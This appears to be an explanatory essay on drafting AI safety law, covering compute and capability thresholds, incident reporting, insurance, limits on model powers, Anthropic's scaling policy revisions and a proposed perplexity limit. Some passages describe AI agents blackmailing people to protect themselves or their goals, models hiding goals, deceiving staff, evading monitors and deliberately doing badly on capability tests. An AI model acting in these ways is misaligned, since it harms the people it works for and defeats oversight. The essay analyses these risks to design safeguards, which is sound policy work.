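A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it now indicates danger less reliably than it once did. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most frontier laws assume ability comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to models that gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, according to an Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Legislators can also count later stages of training, as California does, but this count still excludes the computation a model uses when it answers.

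Capability thresholds are more closely tied to danger than computation thresholds, but test results are often unclear. A law can settle unclear cases in advance by treating a model as above the threshold unless tests give good evidence that it is below. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with weapons. Legislators could combine the two kinds of threshold, using computation to decide which developers must test their models and test results to decide what else those developers must do.

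### Getting information out of companies

Any duty to report incidents, including California's, gives a developer a reason not to look for them. American aviation has reduced a similar problem by rewarding disclosure. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The programme has collected more than two million reports, though nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented.

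A pilot usually notices a near miss, but a developer may not notice that its model deceived someone. A reporting law for AI must therefore also require developers to keep logs and search a random sample of them. If a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 actions, reviewers who read 30,000 randomly chosen actions have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, provided they recognise it.

Employees are another source of information. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the securities regulator. In health care, where a federal law often pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. This suggests that rewards matter as well as protection from dismissal. But employees cannot report a model's goal if nobody in the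 company knows about it.

Penalties for false statements work when officials can compare a claim with a company's records. In 2024, two American investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had lied about using AI. But as with the FTC's rule on advertising, a company can avoid penalties by making no claims. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to answer set questions, such as "What share of planted hidden goals did your auditors find?" Four senators from both parties introduced a bill in September that would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

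Outside researchers can check some of those answers if they have a right to see the evidence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes five principles for AI legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access. METR's review of Anthropic is good evidence that access matters, because the withheld examples changed METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Europe's experience with social media suggests that a legal right is not enough. EU law entitles qualified researchers to data from the largest platforms, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing them. An AI law would need deadlines and a quick way to settle disputes over what a developer may withhold.

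### Insurance and limits on powers

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect as well. Suppose an insurer covers the accounts model for $1 billion and puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.5%. The premium must be at least $5 million a year to cover expected claims. If a program that blocks unconfirmed payments cuts the chance to 0.1%, the premium can fall to $1 million, so installing it saves the developer up to $4 million a year. For much the same reason, American insurers in the 1860s began inspecting the steam boilers they covered. Those inspectors could see a cracked boiler plate, but insurers have no better test for a model's hidden goals than anyone else.

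Insurance cover may also be far too small. A $1 billion policy would pay for only 1% of a $100 billion catastrophe. American nuclear law partly addresses this problem by making every reactor operator contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, although it also caps what the industry pays. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another.

Amodei wants companies that comply with AI legislation to remain liable under existing law, but only if they fail to take reasonable care. People harmed by a model with a hidden goal that no test could have found would therefore usually get no compensation.

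Limits on a model's powers restrict what it can do, whatever its goals are. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Gomez with simulated companies in which AI agents could blackmail someone to protect themselves or their goals. When the agents could instead refer the matter to someone else, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review, the average blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1%. Seth and Sankarapu stress that the underlying tendency remained. The result is encouraging for deployers, but it also shows how much a model's safety could depend on a control that a customer might switch off.

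Rules can also limit how a developer uses its own model. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. An inspector could use computing logs to check whether a company had waited. A company might evade the rule by describing research as testing, so the rule would need to define both.

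### Drafting around what tests can show

Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws distinguish claims that tests can support from claims that something is absent, such as hidden goals, and require different evidence for each. A clause on invoice errors can set a pass mark, but a clause on hidden goals should specify the work a developer must do and avoid treating a clean result as proof. Seth and Sankarapu also say that if no one can make evidence from a model's internals reproducible, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

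The law can also require every test report to state what a pass does not show. The developer of the accounts model might have to write: "The model diverted no money in 3,000 simulated payments. These tests would probably miss diversion that occurs only in rare conditions." Customers may ignore such warnings, as they often ignore those on vitamin bottles, so it would also help to forbid officials and sellers from citing a pass as evidence that a model is aligned.

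Because models and tests change quickly, a clause should have a review date. Legislators can make the review more demanding by letting the clause expire unless they renew it, but this does not guarantee careful thought. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiring safety rule could also lapse while it is still needed, since opponents only need to delay the vote. A safer design would keep the rule in force and require the regulator to publish, every two years, which problems its tests have found and missed.

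Legislators can also write a stricter duty now that takes effect only after someone validates a method of meeting it. For example, developers might have to pass an audit for hidden goals starting one year after a method is shown to find at least 90% of the goals planted in models its inventors have never seen. To show this with 95% confidence, the method would have to find the planted goal in all of 29 models, because a method that finds only 90% would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If it missed one, it would have to find 45 out of 46. The trial would also have to include models with no planted goals, to measure false alarms.

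Somebody would still have to judge whether planted goals resemble natural ones closely enough. Developers have a financial interest in concluding that no method works yet, while companies that sell auditing tools have one in concluding that theirs does. A panel of scientists with no stake in either kind of company could decide, using criteria it publishes before the trial. The regulator could then have six months to adopt the panel's finding or explain why it won't. Congress or a court could reverse an unreasonable decision, though neither has the panel's expertise.

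Seth and Sankarapu have designed a pilot that could supply some of the evidence. A developer would claim that its model reliably does something testable, such as refusing to give detailed help with a biological weapon. It would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects, from the model's activity, when a request calls for a refusal
- an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on
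- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training

An outside verifier would repeat the work in a sealed computing environment and publish the outcome even if it failed. An independent body would set minimum scores that the developer and verifier could not lower, including an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe.

Probes and smaller experiments are feasible on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but the full pilot is not yet practical for the largest models. A developer might also train a model to produce the expected internal signals. The pilot excludes any claim that testers cannot judge on a set of examples, so in its present form it could not validate a test for the absence of hidden goals.

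### Redrafting a clause on hidden objectives

Suppose a bill requires the developer to ensure that a model "has no hidden objectives", which nobody can verify. At least three enforceable requirements could replace this clause, but each would provide less protection.

A law could require a search for hidden objectives: "Before release, the developer shall give a qualified outside evaluator access to the model's weights for 30 working days to search for hidden objectives, and shall publish the methods, the results and the rate at which those methods find planted objectives." An official can check compliance using the contract, the access logs and the report. Customers lose the assurance that a model on sale has no hidden objectives.

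A rule can limit the model's powers: "The developer shall ensure that the model cannot pay a new account, change its own permissions or alter its logs without approval through a system that the model does not control." An engineer can test this limit by trying to get around it. The limit would have stopped the $40 million payment, because nobody had confirmed the supplier's new details. The rule covers only the listed actions, so the model could still mislead the finance director in a report or write insecure code.

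A rule could require developers to act on evidence of misalignment and pay for harm: "A developer that finds evidence of the model pursuing an objective outside its published specification shall report it within 72 hours and suspend the affected use. It shall compensate anyone harmed, without proof of fault, and carry $1 billion of insurance." A court can compare the model's conduct with the specification. However, compensation would reach a customer only after the loss, and it could not help people killed in a catastrophe.

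A legislature could require developers to search a model for hidden objectives, limit its powers and carry insurance, since the three requirements are compatible. Even together, they would not provide the assurance of alignment that the original wording called for.

### What Anthropic promised to do if safeguards fell behind

Companies have also tried writing conditions for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained what *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as one for biology relevant to weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful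 models" if its safeguards fell behind.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that its safeguards for a later safety level might depend on unsolved research, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to do something catastrophic. Taken literally, this commitment could have banned Anthropic's own next model, just as a law requiring verified alignment would. Version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024, set a more achievable requirement. Once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

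Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also provides for regular risk reports, outside reviews of those reports, and a published roadmap of safety goals. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders finding, roughly, both that Anthropic leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

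Anthropic gave both competitive and scientific reasons for the change. It said the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Anthropic also found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Better tests might have resolved the ambiguity but would not have changed what competitors were doing.

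Critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that employees had never described the commitments as depending on competitors, and called the change massive. The criticism is mostly fair, although the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. A defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if they had thought this way at the time.

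The risk reports have been useful, since METR reviewed one of them in October. Anthropic also said in November that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, so a company can slow down without having promised to do so unconditionally. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and could rewrite its policy whenever it became expensive. A law could make such promises more reliable without dictating their content. It could require 90 days' notice before a company weakens one, and keep the old version in force for models already in training. California currently requires only that a large developer publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days of making it.

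### Should developers agree to limit perplexity?

Every developer faces the problem that led Anthropic to drop the pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that industry leaders increasingly saw a need to slow down but that no company could risk slowing down alone. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

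They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *pᵢ*. The model's loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

with the sum running over all *N* tokens, and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. A lower figure means better prediction.

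One clear advantage of perplexity over a compute threshold is that it falls when researchers find a way to train a better model with the same computation, while a count of operations stays the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity was "directionally much better" than compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

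On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The main one, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss measures only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

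*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's other objections. A developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, and it would have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

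*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that can never write the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A subtler developer might multiply every probability by 0.9 and assign the remaining 10% to nonsense words. This would raise perplexity by 11% (1/0.9) without making the model any less capable. Auditors who read the code would probably catch both tricks, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick.

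Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, then improve very quickly once it ended or someone broke it. They still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would prefer that it also limit research into new methods. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more relevant to the danger, but a model could deliberately do badly on the first two.

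Deciding when developers may pass a limit is harder. Perplexity can show that a model has reached the limit, but not that the safeguards are sufficient. If "sufficient" means that the model is aligned, the decision again requires verifying alignment. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers could partly check this by planting misbehaviour and seeing whether the monitors catch it.

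Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A government could answer much of this criticism by choosing the limit, the test text and the auditor.

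### Do measurable rules miss the main danger?

Critics can object that all these rules regulate what officials can measure, while the main danger is a capable model with a goal nobody has detected. A developer could file every report, pass every drill, buy insurance and still release such a model. Seth and Sankarapu think the problem tends to reinforce itself. Companies want to release quickly, governments want their own industries to win, and behavioural tests are easier than examining a model's internals. Once one law accepts those tests as evidence, the drafters of the next law are likely to do the same.

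Defenders can reply that limits on a model's powers address the danger without measuring its goal, as the block on unconfirmed payments does for the accounts model. Limits on capability work similarly, because a model that lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe cannot cause one alone. Logs, incident reports and outside access also give researchers examples of natural misbehaviour, which they need to test their detection methods.

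These replies are convincing for models that cannot reliably defeat the controls around them because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a control limits risk only while it works. The replies are much weaker for a model that can find flaws in the payment program, persuade a manager to approve a transfer and hide both from its monitors.

Legislators could write that condition into law by barring developers from deploying any model that evades their monitoring in tests until the monitoring improves. Because a model might hide this ability, legislators could apply the ban even if it evades monitoring in only some runs, for example one in twenty. They could also require testers to train the model to evade the monitors before measuring how well it does so.
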